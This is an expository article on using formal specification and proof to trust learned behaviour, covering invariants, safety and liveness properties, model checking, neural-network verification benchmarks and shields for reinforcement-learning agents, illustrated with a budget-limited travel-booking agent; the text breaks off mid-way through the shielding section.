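# Formal specification and proof as grounds for trusting learned behaviour

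## Specifications, proofs and acquired behaviour

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a system obeys a rule written in a language with exact meaning. In the 1960s, Robert Floyd and others began proving by hand that short programs did what they should. The work was tedious, and Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall in *Model Checking* that even a short program might need a long proof. Automatic methods, which the three helped to found in the early 1980s, took over much of this work, first for circuits and communication protocols. For most of this history, people designed the systems being verified step by step. Many systems that people now want to verify instead got their behaviour when an engineer trained a neural network on examples, a user taught a robot by demonstration, or a language model wrote a program from a two-line request. Behaviour that a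 system gets in one of these ways, without a person programming each step, is *acquired behaviour*.

Acquired behaviour raises a question of trust because nobody can ask its author why a given step is there. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) argues that as learned control policies for robots spread, so does the need for the people affected to be able to check them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes software developers who accept machine-written code with little or no review. Such code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests, but it can still be wrong.

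One can trust a system like this on its record, by running it many times and looking at what happened. But no record can cover every case. In its standard for checking software, the engineering body IEEE (2005) contrasts the unlimited combinations of conditions a system may meet with the finite set of tests and analyses anyone can carry out.

Suppose a software agent buys a trip for a user who has set a limit of £500. A language model reads and chooses offers, and ordinary code makes the payments. In 1,000 trial trips, the agent has never gone over the limit. If a trip consists of five purchases, each at a whole number of pounds from 1 to 500, there are 500⁵ possible price sequences, roughly 31 trillion, and the trials covered at most one in 31 billion of them. That overstates the problem a little, since testers normally assume that similar inputs get similar treatment and try one of each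 kind. But with a learned component, it's hard to know which inputs count as similar. A £40 baggage fee that appears only on the last screen might be a trivial variation, or it might make the agent get the total wrong.

A proof covers all 31 trillion sequences at once, and the longer ones too. To get a proof, someone must first write down exactly what the agent must not do.

### States, traces and properties

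A *state* is a snapshot of everything relevant about a system at one moment. For the travel agent, it might hold the total spent so far, the price under consideration, and whether the user has a ticket. A *trace* is the sequence of states the system passes through in one run. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat every trace as infinite. If a program stops, they repeat its last state for ever. This convention lets them use the same definitions for programs that finish and programs that don't.

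A *property* is then the set of traces that meet some condition. The property holds for a program if every trace the program can produce belongs to the set, so a single bad trace defeats the claim, however unlikely it is. Whether a trace meets the property must also depend on that trace alone. "Users spend £300 on average" is not a property in this sense, because no single trace could break it.

A *specification* is a statement, in a language with exact meaning, of what a system must or must not do, and it consists of one or more properties. Temporal logic is a common language for writing them. It adds to ordinary logic a few operators about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In this language the user's limit becomes

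always (spent ≤ 500)

A trip whose total runs 0, 180, 430, 430, … meets the rule, but one that runs 0, 180, 520, 430, … breaks it at the third state, and the refund that follows does not undo the violation.

### A complete proof of the budget rule

Here is a purchase routine in three lines. The model proposes offers, and the routine decides whether to pay.

```
1  spent := 0
2  repeat:  price := price of the next offer the model proposes
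3           if spent + price ≤ 500, then pay, and set spent := spent + price
```

Each execution of a line counts as one step. The proof uses a method that Floyd formulated in 1967. MIT OpenCourseWare's *State Machines* (2015) presents it as induction adapted to step-by-step processes. An *invariant* is a condition that is true at the start and, if true before any step, is still true after it. Such a condition is true in every state the system can reach. The claim is that "spent ≤ 500" is an invariant of the routine.

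*Start.* After line 1, spent is 0, and 0 ≤ 500.

*Step.* Assume that spent ≤ 500 at some point in the run, and consider whichever line comes next.

- Line 2 changes only the price, so spent stays where it was.
- If the test in line 3 fails, nothing changes.
- If the test passes, the new value of spent is the old value plus the price, and the test has just established that this sum is at most 500.

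In each case spent ≤ 500 still holds afterwards. By induction it holds in every reachable state, so every trace of the routine meets "always (spent ≤ 500)".

According to the MIT text, when Floyd first explained the principle to Albert Meyer, a new colleague, Meyer privately wondered how anyone so brilliant could get excited about something so obvious. Floyd was excited by how many programs the method could handle.

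The proof treats the model only as a source of prices and holds for any price, including a negative one. It therefore covers a well-trained model, a badly trained one and one that an attacker has tampered with, and nobody had to understand the learned part to prove it. But the result concerns only the few lines of ordinary code through which the model's choices must pass, and a variable called "spent", which is not the same as the user's bank balance.

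A small change to a program can make a rule harder to prove even though the rule stays true. Suppose the programmer adds a second variable, "left", which starts at 500. The routine now pays if price ≤ left, and after each payment it adds the price to spent and subtracts it from left. The total still never passes £500, but the same induction fails. It assumes only that spent ≤ 500, which allows the state spent = 450 and left = 100, even though no real run can reach it. From that state, a £100 purchase brings the total to £550.

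The remedy is to prove the stronger condition that spent + left = 500 and left ≥ 0. This is true at the start (0 + 500). Each purchase moves an amount from left to spent, which keeps the sum at 500, and the test ensures that left doesn't go below zero. The budget rule follows, because spent = 500 − left. According to the MIT text, a condition can be true of every reachable state without being preserved by every step, and finding a preserved condition that implies the wanted one is a separate task. For larger programs, this task often takes most of the ingenuity.

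### Safety and liveness

An agent that never buys anything satisfies the budget rule, so the user needs a different sort of property to require that it also buy a ticket. Leslie Lamport distinguished the two sorts informally in 1977. A safety property holds if some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property holds if some "good thing" eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider later defined both formally. Here, α denotes a finite beginning of a trace and β an infinite continuation.

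- P is a *safety property* if every trace outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β. Once the violation has happened, no future can repair it.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning α has at least one β such that αβ is in P. However badly things have gone so far, the requirement can still come true.

"Always (spent ≤ 500)" is a safety property, because once the total reaches £501, no later state can undo the violation. "Eventually (the agent has bought a ticket)" is a liveness property, because a purchase may still follow any number of failed searches. The continuation β can be any sequence of states, including ones that this particular agent could never produce. If the agent has no payment card, it will never buy a ticket, but "eventually" is still a liveness property that the agent fails to satisfy.

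"Safety" here is a technical term, narrower than the everyday word. "The agent never issues a refund" and "the agent never buys a ticket" are both safety properties. A safety property can also depend on more than one state. Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, part of a guide to a specification language, gives an example in which at least one of two servers should stay online throughout. The rule fails because each server goes offline in turn, although no single state is wrong by itself. In the travel example, "the recorded total never goes down" also depends on more than one state. A total of £430 is acceptable, and so is £520 if the limit is higher, but a move from £520 to £430 breaks the rule.

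Adding a deadline can also turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The agent has bought a ticket by its fortieth attempt" is a safety property, even though it requires something good to happen, because forty attempts without a ticket violate it permanently. If the requirement is only that the agent eventually buys a ticket, no finite log of its activity can show that it has failed.

Alpern and Schneider's main theorem is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They prove it with topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets, but it also has an elementary proof.

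1. Let C contain every trace whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in P. C includes P itself. It is a safety property, because a trace is outside C only if some beginning of it has no continuation in P, and nothing later can change that.
2. Let L contain every trace except those that are in C but not in P. The traces that belong to both C and L are then exactly the traces in P.
3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite beginning α. If α has a continuation in P, the resulting trace is in L, since L includes P. If it has none, every trace that begins with α is outside C, and so it is in L. Either way α has a continuation in L.

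For "the agent eventually buys a ticket and never spends more than £500", C is the budget rule, and L contains the traces in which the agent at some point buys a ticket or overspends. The split isn't unique, because the narrower property "eventually buys a ticket" could replace L. The same paper shows that if a system has more than one state, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties.

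The distinction between safety and liveness matters mainly because they require different proofs. Proving a safety property requires an invariant. Proving a liveness property requires showing that the system can't delay the required event for ever, usually by finding a quantity that keeps decreasing and has a lower bound. Suppose the agent works through a list of 40 offers and removes one on each pass. The number of offers left is a whole number that decreases every time and can't go below zero, so the routine stops within 40 passes.

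That proves the routine stops, but not that the agent buys a ticket. To prove that it buys one, we would have to assume that some fare on the list fits the money left when its turn comes, that the model proposes it, and that the seller accepts the payment. The budget proof needed no facts about airlines or the model. A purchase is therefore harder to guarantee than staying within budget, though I suspect most readers would guess that the two are about equally hard.

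### How people make the proofs

Nobody wants to write inductions by hand for a sizable program. Several kinds of tool automate part of the proof, and they differ in what they leave to the human.

*Model checking* is an automatic search through all the reachable states of a model for a violation of a property. Fisher and Dennis, in *Verifiable Autonomy*, illustrate it with a program that picks a number from 1 to 4 at random and then moves it one step at a time towards 2. The property is "eventually the number is 2". The checker takes the negation, "the number is never 2", and explores the program alongside it, looking for a run that fits both. All four possible runs (2; 1, 2; 3, 2; and 4, 3, 2) reach 2, so the property holds. When the search does find a bad run, it returns that run as a *counterexample*. For example, the travel agent might book a flight and a hotel in parallel, using two copies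 of the purchase routine that share one total, with testing the price and paying now separate steps. Each booking costs £300. Both tests pass while the total is still 0, then both payments go through, and the total is £600. A person could easily miss this sequence, but a model checker would print it. A person still has to build the model, write the formula, and work out whether a counterexample reveals a fault in the program, the model or the formula.

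The main obstacle is the number of states. Clarke and colleagues note that *n* processes with *m* states each can have *mⁿ* joint states, so ten parallel bookings with 20 states each could have about ten trillion. They put the limit of simple enumeration at around a million states. Representing whole sets of states compactly has raised that limit past 10¹²⁰ for some systems. Engineers also check simplified models that leave out detail, which is sound for rules about all runs, such as the budget rule, provided the simplified model allows everything the real system can do.

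*Automatic solvers* take a list of logical constraints and either return values that meet all of them or report that no such values exist. To check the induction step above, we ask the solver for numbers such that spent ≤ 500, spent + price ≤ 500, and the new total, spent + price, is greater than 500. The last two constraints contradict each other, so the solver reports that no such numbers exist, which proves the step for every possible price. With the "left" version and the weak invariant, the solver could return 450, 100 and 100, the impossible state that blocked the proof by hand. In languages such as Dafny, F* and Verus, which Lahiri describes as "verification-aware", the programmer writes conditions next to the code and a verifier checks them for all inputs, typically with a solver of this kind. The programmer strengthens the conditions when the solver can't complete the proof. Certora's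 prover assumes an invariant, executes a piece of code and then checks the invariant again. Certora warns in its manual that any extra assumptions the user adds can make the result unsound if they don't hold every time the code runs. Model checkers also use solvers. Clarke and colleagues report that a solver took 69 seconds to find an error 37 steps deep in a circuit with 9,510 memory elements, which became a formula with four million variables.

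*Proof assistants*, such as Lean and Isabelle, require more human work but can handle more general statements. A person states a theorem, chooses a strategy, such as induction on the number of purchases, and breaks the argument into lemmas. The assistant fills in routine steps and checks every inference against the rules of logic. The resulting proof could cover every budget and every list of offers, of any length, instead of only a budget of £500. Language models now find some of the steps, which are checked in the same way as steps found by people. But a person still has to read the theorem and decide that it is the one worth proving.

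### Verification and validation

None of these tools can check whether £500 was the right number, or whether "spent" counts the right payments. The IEEE standard distinguishes *verification*, which provides evidence that software conforms to its requirements, from *validation*, which provides evidence that it will "solve the right problem" and satisfy its intended use and its users' needs. The current edition, IEEE (2025), keeps both definitions and extends them from software to hardware and whole systems.

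Verification and validation are not always distinguished this clearly. NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), a procedure for independent checks on mission software, reproduces the IEEE wording but also lists another sense of validation, evaluating a system against its "specified requirements", which is hard to distinguish from verification. Hurley and colleagues side with the IEEE, but mention that some people doubt whether the two are distinct activities. The distinction is worth keeping for formal proof. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, and validation is checking that the specification, and the system that meets it, are what the user wanted.

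The induction above is verification, so it could not reveal that the user meant the £500 to include the train to the airport, or to be a limit per person. An agent that buys a £90 ticket for the wrong week keeps the budget rule but still fails the user. Automatic checks can find some faults in a specification. Sifakis, in his part of the lecture with Clarke and Emerson, notes that a tool can determine whether any system could meet a set of requirements, which catches rules that contradict each other. However, he reports no consensus on how to ensure that the requirements leave out nothing important, or even on what completeness would mean.

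So people have to validate a specification by judging whether everything the formula permits is acceptable to them. They are not especially good at this. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, participants judged whether a formal specification guaranteed a win in a simple grid game and were right 65% of the time.

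## Proving properties of learned plans and neural networks

The budget rule could be proved without examining the model, because the model could spend the user's money only through ordinary code. Other rules concern the learned behaviour itself, such as how a network steers an aircraft or how a robot follows rules its owner taught it, so the proof has to cover that behaviour. How hard this is depends mainly on how the system stores what it has learned. A model checker can search a learned plan if the plan has a manageable number of states, and a short program can compare taught rules in pairs. A neural network is one long formula containing thousands or millions of numbers, and it needs its own methods.

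### Plans that change after the check

A proof about an agent's plan may no longer apply once the agent learns something and changes the plan. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) studies this problem for agents that adapt while they work. Each agent's plan is a finite-state machine, a set of states joined by transitions, each labelled with the actions that trigger it. An evolutionary algorithm can produce the first plan by making random changes and keeping the versions that perform well. A model checker verifies this plan before the agent starts work. The agent then changes its plan one small step at a time, and after each step it needs to know quickly whether the verified properties still hold.

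Gordon considers two kinds of rule. "Never *p*" forbids an action and is a safety property. "Every *p* is eventually followed by *q*" is a liveness property, which Gordon calls a response property.

Suppose the travel agent has a plan with three states:

- In *Searching*, it can search and stay there, or hold a fare and move to *Holding*.
- In *Holding*, it can only check the fare's conditions, which takes it to *Checked*.
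- In *Checked*, it can only pay, after which it returns to *Searching* for the next part of the trip.

This plan meets the rules "the agent never pays a deposit" and "every hold is eventually followed by a payment". Gordon worked out which changes to a single plan cannot break such rules, so the plan does not need to be checked again after those changes.

| Change to the plan | "Never *p*" | "Every *p* is eventually followed by *q*" |
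|---|---|---|
| Remove a transition, or remove an action from one | Still true | Still true |
| Move an action to another existing transition from the same state, or to a loop back to that state | Still true | Needs a new check |
| Move an action to a new transition that leads to a different state | Needs a new check | Needs a new check |
| Add an action or a transition | Needs a new check | Needs a new check |

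The result for removals has a one-line proof. Let T be the set of traces the old plan can produce and T′ the set for the new plan. A removal creates no new traces, so T′ is a subset of T. If every trace in T has the property, so does every trace in T′. A deletion that cuts the path from the hold to the payment eliminates the traces that used that path, so it doesn't break the response rule, though Gordon notes that one might expect it to.

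However, Gordon's definition counts only runs that go on for ever. If learning deletes "pay" from *Checked*, the agent holds a fare, checks it and gets stuck. This run is finite, so the definition excludes it and the response rule remains formally true. Under Alpern and Schneider's convention, the last state would repeat for ever and the run would violate the rule. Gordon assumes that the learning procedure always leaves the agent a next step, and defers to later work the check that a plan still does anything.

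Moving an action is riskier. Suppose learning redirects "check" so that it leads from *Holding* back to *Holding*. This gives the agent no new actions, so it still never pays a deposit, but it can now hold a fare and check it forever without paying. A move that creates a new transition to another state can also break the deposit rule. If the plan contained an unreachable state in which the agent pays deposits, the new transition might make that state reachable.

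When several agents each change their own plan, only removals are still guaranteed to be harmless. In Gordon's example, a rover collects samples on another planet and passes them to a second rover, which delivers them to a lander. The second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting to Earth. The three original plans meet this rule. The lander then changes one transition so that it keeps transmitting in a situation where it used to switch to receiving. This kind of move is harmless in the lander's own plan, but in the joint plan it makes a new state reachable, in which the second rover is ready to deliver and the lander is still transmitting. At the next step, the plans allow the rover to deliver while the lander transmits, which breaks the rule.

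### Checking only what changed

When a change might break a rule, the agent has to check again, but it doesn't have to repeat the whole check. Gordon's general method first updates only the joint transitions that involve the altered transition. It then restarts the search from the reachable states where the change takes effect, follows only the altered action out of them, and continues as usual from there. The search can skip whatever comes before the change, because the change can't have affected it.

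A much faster test works when a single plan, or one joint plan that all the agents share, gains an action on an existing transition. For a "never *p*" rule, the test only needs to check whether the new action is forbidden. For a response rule, it rejects the new action if that action requires a response. It also rejects the action if everything previously allowed on that transition counted as a response and the new action doesn't, since some run may have depended on getting its response there. The test examines only one transition, so it takes no longer for a large plan than for a small one.

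Gordon reports that this last test was up to half a billion times faster than a complete model check of the altered plan. Gordon generated random plans for three agents with up to 45 states each (91,125 joint states) and added an action at random. Averaged over 30 runs on the larger plans, the complete check of a response rule took 2,870 seconds, about 48 minutes, on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation, while the quick test took six millionths of a second. For "never *p*" rules, the equivalent test was about 100,000 times faster than the complete check.

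I think the half-billion figure overstates the quick test's advantage. The complete check looked for every violation, found 12,553 of them on average, and ran a further search for each one, whereas the quick test only accepts or rejects the change. In a different experiment, where random changes happened to cause no violations, the complete method took 0.77 seconds for response rules and Gordon's general incremental method took 0.09 seconds, a useful but much smaller speedup of about eight times.

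The quick test for response rules also rejects many harmless changes. A third of its verdicts were false alarms for plans with 25 states per agent, and half were for plans with 45. Gordon replies that an agent can try many alternatives in the time that one complete check would take. Speed alone doesn't make the test useful, because a test that rejected every change would be even faster and would also never let a bad change through. The test's value depends on how many useful changes it accepts, which timings on random plans can't show.

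### Rules that a user teaches a robot

In Gordon's scheme, an agent whose change is rejected tries another one, but a person who teaches a robot has to understand what went wrong. Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, studied this in a furnished house near the University of Hertfordshire, with a mobile robot and more than 60 sensors. Users taught the robot by choosing on a screen what it should do and when.

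The system stores each lesson as a rule with conditions, actions and a priority. If the conditions of several rules are true at once, the robot follows the rule with the highest priority. If their priorities are equal, it may follow any of them. The researchers had used model checkers on this robot before but judged the counterexamples too complex to explain to users, so they chose a simpler check that compares the rules without running the robot.

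Rule A *overrides* rule B if every condition of A is also a condition of B and A has the higher priority. Suppose an existing rule sends the robot to the kitchen whenever the fridge door is open. A user adds a lower-priority rule that sends the robot to the sofa to report the open door if the fridge door is open and someone is on the sofa. Whenever the new rule applies, the old one also applies and takes precedence, so the new rule never runs. If the priorities are equal, A *interferes* with B, and B might never run. The check also covers the reverse cases, which Koay and colleagues call potential overriding and potential interference. In these, the rule with more conditions can displace the simpler one, but only when its extra conditions are true. A full comparison takes less than a second.

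Users don't have to write a specification for the check. Its designers decided in advance that a taught rule should be able to run, which makes sense whatever the user teaches.

Twenty people aged 26 to 69 took part, and eight of them had programmed robots before. They played newly hired technicians who had to set up the robot for "Ethel", a fictional older woman. They had to make the robot come to the kitchen with its tray raised whenever the kettle, fridge or microwave was in use. A later instruction was to make it ask Ethel whether she was making tea and go to the sofa when the kettle was on. The two rules interfered because they shared the condition "the kettle is on" and had equal priority. Another pair of rules conflicted over the open fridge door. Each participant received warnings for one part of the assignment but not the other, and half had the warnings first.

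The warnings didn't make the system noticeably harder to use. It scored 80 out of 100 for usability with them and 78 without. With warnings, 19 of the 20 participants said that the system probably or definitely helped them understand how behaviours can interfere with each other, compared with 14 without. Fifteen said the same about resolving inconsistent instructions, compared with 9 without. The researchers found both of these differences statistically significant. They found no significant effect of programming experience, but with groups of eight and twelve people, they could easily have missed one.

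These answers are weak evidence of understanding, because participants rated their own understanding and nobody tested it. The ten who began without warnings gave the system an average of 4.0 out of 5 for helping them understand interference before they had seen a warning. They had watched the robot fail to do what they'd taught it, which may also have helped them understand.

When a warning appeared, participants could delete a rule, amend it or ignore the problem. Koay and colleagues don't report how many chose each option, or whether the repaired rules did what Ethel needed. They describe resolving conflicts as a separate problem from detecting them.

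The check can also miss conflicts. Ethel's robot has one rule to come to the kitchen when the kettle is on and another to come to the sofa when she sits there. If she puts the kettle on and sits on the sofa to wait, both rules apply and the robot may follow either. But neither rule's conditions include the other's, so none of the four definitions covers this case and the user gets no warning. A model checker could find the conflict, as long as its model of the house allows someone to sit down while the kettle is on.

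### Proving a bound on a small network

A neural network is made of units rather than a list of rules that can be compared. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers set during training, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

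y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The property to prove is that y ≤ 1 for all permitted inputs. The simplest method is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers.

1. Both differences, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, lie between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU turns the negative part of each range into zero, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This is correct, but it doesn't prove the property, because the calculation allows both units to output 1 at once. In fact, the first outputs 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The ranges don't capture this connection between the units' outputs.

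Splitting the problem into two cases restores it. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the first unit outputs zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. There are no other cases, so y ≤ 1 everywhere.

This method is called *branch and bound*. A verifier quickly computes an upper limit that the output cannot exceed. If the limit satisfies the property, the verifier is finished. Otherwise, it searches for an input that breaks the property, and if it finds none, it splits the problem and repeats these steps on each part. If the claim had been y ≤ 0.9, the limit of 1 would have been too high in both cases, and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would have been a counterexample.

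Verification is difficult because the number of cases can double with each additional ReLU unit. Each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so ten units allow up to 1,024 combinations and 300 units allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations are impossible, such as the one in the example that requires both units to be positive. A unit whose input is positive throughout the permitted range also doesn't need splitting. Even so, a verifier that had to examine a large share of the combinations for 300 units would never finish.

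Verifiers therefore try to compute better limits, so that they have to split less often. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, because the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the proof needs no cases. It succeeds because each limit is still a formula in x₁ and x₂, so it keeps the connection that the ranges discarded. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear limits of this kind with branch and bound. The tool adjusts the lines to make the limits as tight as it can and splits only where they are still too loose.

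A verifier can split the input ranges instead of the units. Cutting both ranges in half makes four squares, and the simple range method gives a limit of 1 in each. With five inputs, one cut per input makes 32 boxes. With the roughly 150,000 numbers in a photograph, this approach is hopeless. The number of inputs that can vary therefore affects the difficulty at least as much as the size of the network.

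### From aircraft networks to the 2025 competition

The best-known test case is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible steering advisories. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLU units. Reluplex splits a unit into cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 of the ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLU units. One property they checked was that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit.

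Verifying the ACAS Xu networks was a research problem in 2017. Since release R2026a of its software, MathWorks has offered a tutorial on it, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. The networks are still used in VNN-COMP, an annual competition, where they are now among the smaller entries. The 2025 competition compared seven tools on 25 sets of problems, and the next round was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The sets vary widely in size, as these examples from Kaulen and colleagues show.

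| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | A score stays below a limit when the other aircraft is distant and slow |
| Lifetime of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | The predicted lifetime stays in a certain range if the sensor readings do |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label of an image stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 |
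| Image generator with distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The estimated distance stays close to the requested one |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | The label stays the same if selected pixels change slightly |

The largest network, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the organisers set the problems, and a tool scores zero on any it can't decide in time, so the network's size doesn't show that anyone proved its harder properties. Some of its problems change a single pixel, which leaves most of the calculation almost fixed, so few units need splitting. Others change all the pixels. Each proof applies only to one photograph and slightly altered versions of it.

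The vision transformers are a better guide to language models because both use the same basic architecture. Transformers contain several functions harder to bound than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had to reduce the networks to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. These models correctly label only about 60% of ordinary test images. The model that reads offers for the travel agent would have billions of parameters, so a direct proof about it is far beyond anything in this competition.

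A tool's report that a property holds isn't always a proof. SobolBox, which came seventh, tests a large sample of inputs, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Another tool, NNV, has a mode for larger networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees. The scoring discourages guesses by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. When tools give different answers, the organisers run any proposed counterexample through the network and accept the claimed violation only if the counterexample breaks the property. A false "proof" could therefore go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample.

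### Certificates for networks that control something

Each property in the table concerns a single calculation. If a network controls a drone, each output moves the drone and so changes the next input. A proof about the drone's flight therefore has to cover whole traces, as the proof of the budget rule did.

A *certificate* is a function that reduces this problem to a check of one step. Take a simplified drone whose state is just its distance x from a target, in metres, and suppose that it starts within 10 metres. If a verifier can prove that for every x from 0 to 10 the next distance is at most 0.9x, two conclusions follow:

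- The drone never gets further than 10 metres away, because no step can take it from inside that limit to outside it.
- It gets closer at every step, and after 22 steps it is less than a metre from the target, since 10 × 0.9²² ≈ 0.98.

The first argument uses a *barrier function*, a function B of the state that is at most zero wherever the system can start and positive in every forbidden state. If no step leads from B ≤ 0 to B > 0, the system never enters a forbidden state. Here B is x − 10, and "B ≤ 0" is an invariant, like "spent ≤ 500". The second argument uses a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step. The number of remaining offers served the same purpose in the proof that the booking routine stops, but that count reaches zero, while a distance may approach zero without reaching it.

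Real drones have momentum, so they may have to move away from the target before approaching it. This means the distance to the target can't be used as a Lyapunov function. Engineers can train a second network to represent a suitable function. If a verifier proves that this function meets the Lyapunov conditions at every state in the chosen region, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

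The α,β-CROWN team contributed a problem of this kind to the 2025 competition, for a drone that flies in two dimensions. The networks have 275 parameters and 6 inputs, and the properties cover rings of states in which the Lyapunov function lies between two values. The team reports that, for networks of this type, a new technique for discarding impossible cases cut the size of the problem and the running time by more than half. This is progress, but the networks are tiny. The team also replaced the drone's equations of motion with another small trained network so that the verifier would only have to handle ReLU units. A proof of stability therefore applies to a trained approximation of the drone.

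### Replacing the network with a decision tree

It's sometimes easier to copy what a network has learned into a decision tree and prove properties of the tree instead. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple comparisons, such as whether the fare is below £200 or the arrival time is before 9 am. Each path through the tree is a short list of these comparisons that ends in an action. A solver therefore has 50 cases to examine in a tree with 50 endings, whereas a network with 50 ReLU units could have about 10¹⁵.

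In 2018, Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER, a method for extracting such trees. It runs the trained network, records what the network does in each situation, and fits a tree to these examples. Then it runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, and adds these records to the examples. Without this step, the tree's first mistake might lead to situations that the examples don't cover. VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a wrong choice would do more harm. In a toy version of the video game Pong, the researchers extracted a tree that performed as well as the original network and proved that the tree never loses.

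The proof is about the tree, so the tree has to be what plays. The network might act differently in a new situation, even if it has agreed with the tree in every situation tried so far. The approach also needs inputs for which simple questions are informative. In Pong, these can be the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, but a question about a single pixel of a photograph reveals almost nothing about what the photograph shows.

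### Input numbers and the things they describe

Every proof in this section leaves a gap between the property proved and the property people want. Suppose a verifier proves that an image classifier will keep its label for a photograph of a stop sign if no colour value changes by more than 1/255. The proof covers only small changes to that one photograph. A driver would want to know that the system recognises stop signs in general, including dirty ones and ones half hidden by a branch. Dirt or a branch can change thousands of colour values by far more than 1/255, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a stop sign.

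ACAS Xu is easier because its inputs have physical meanings. A proof about all distances above a certain value applies to real aircraft as long as the sensor measures distance correctly. If the sensor reports 10,000 metres when the other aircraft is 1,000 metres away, the network can meet its specification and still give dangerous advice.

Some researchers try to close the gap for images by including the camera in what they verify. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of competition problems involving a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. In earlier work, researchers had joined this network to a second one, which had learned to generate the camera's view from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two inputs between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. A property of the combined network can then refer to where the aircraft is, and the verifier has to handle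 only four inputs. But the proof covers only the views that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to snow or long evening shadows if the generator never learned to draw them.

The problems about estimated distance are even further removed from real driving. One network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from that picture. The property to be proved is that the estimate is close to the requested distance. A verifier could prove this even if both networks made the same error about what a car looks like at 20 metres. A set of problems about power grids has a similar weakness. It varies the demand for electricity in a way that, its proposers acknowledge, "does not exactly match physical laws".

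Suppose the travel agent uses a small network to rank offers by price, journey time and number of changes. A reasonable requirement is that if two offers differ only in price, the cheaper one never ranks lower. With only three inputs, a verifier could plausibly prove this for every possible pair of offers. Suppose it does, and one airline then advertises £180 but adds £40 for baggage on its last screen, while another charges £200 with baggage included for an otherwise identical trip. The network receives 180 and 200 as the prices and ranks the £220 trip first, which satisfies the proven property. Excluding this mistake would require a proof that the price entering the network is always the amount the user will pay, and that amount is not among the network's inputs.

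## Checking each action instead of proving the whole behaviour

The proof of the budget rule didn't depend on any facts about the model, and the same approach works for other rules if the model can act only through code that enforces them. The model proposes an action, and a component called a *shield* allows, blocks or replaces it. Engineers then only have to verify the shield.

The travel agent's purchase routine already contains such a check, the test "spent + price ≤ 500". The proof covers every price the model could propose, so it still holds if the developer retrains the model and the model starts choosing first-class tickets. The developer has to redo the proof only after changing the routine or giving the model another way to pay.

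The test can be this short because a purchase that breaks the budget rule does so immediately. With other rules, an action that breaks no rule itself can make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. To block such actions in time, a shield needs a model of what could happen next.

### Computing a shield from a rule and a model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute a shield automatically. Their agents use reinforcement learning, which means that they learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. In one example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a hot-water tank and learns to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The temporal-logic rule has two parts:

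- Always, the level is above 0 and below 100.
- Always, if the valve opens or closes, it keeps its new setting for at least three seconds.

The computation then has five steps.

1. Translate the rule into a finite-state machine, or automaton, whose states record whatever the rule depends on, such as how long the valve has been open. Any violation leads to an error state.
2. Write a second automaton, the *abstraction*, that allows everything the tank might do. It can omit how energy use depends on the water level, which the agent will learn, but it can't omit any possible change in the level.
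3. Combine the two into a game. In each turn the environment chooses what happens to the level, and then the controller chooses "open" or "closed". The controller loses if the game reaches the error state. For the tank, the game has 602 states.
4. Delete the error state. Then delete every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the controller no way to reach a remaining state. Repeat until there is nothing more to delete. The states that remain are the *winning region*.
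5. While the agent runs, permit exactly those actions that lead to a state in the winning region.

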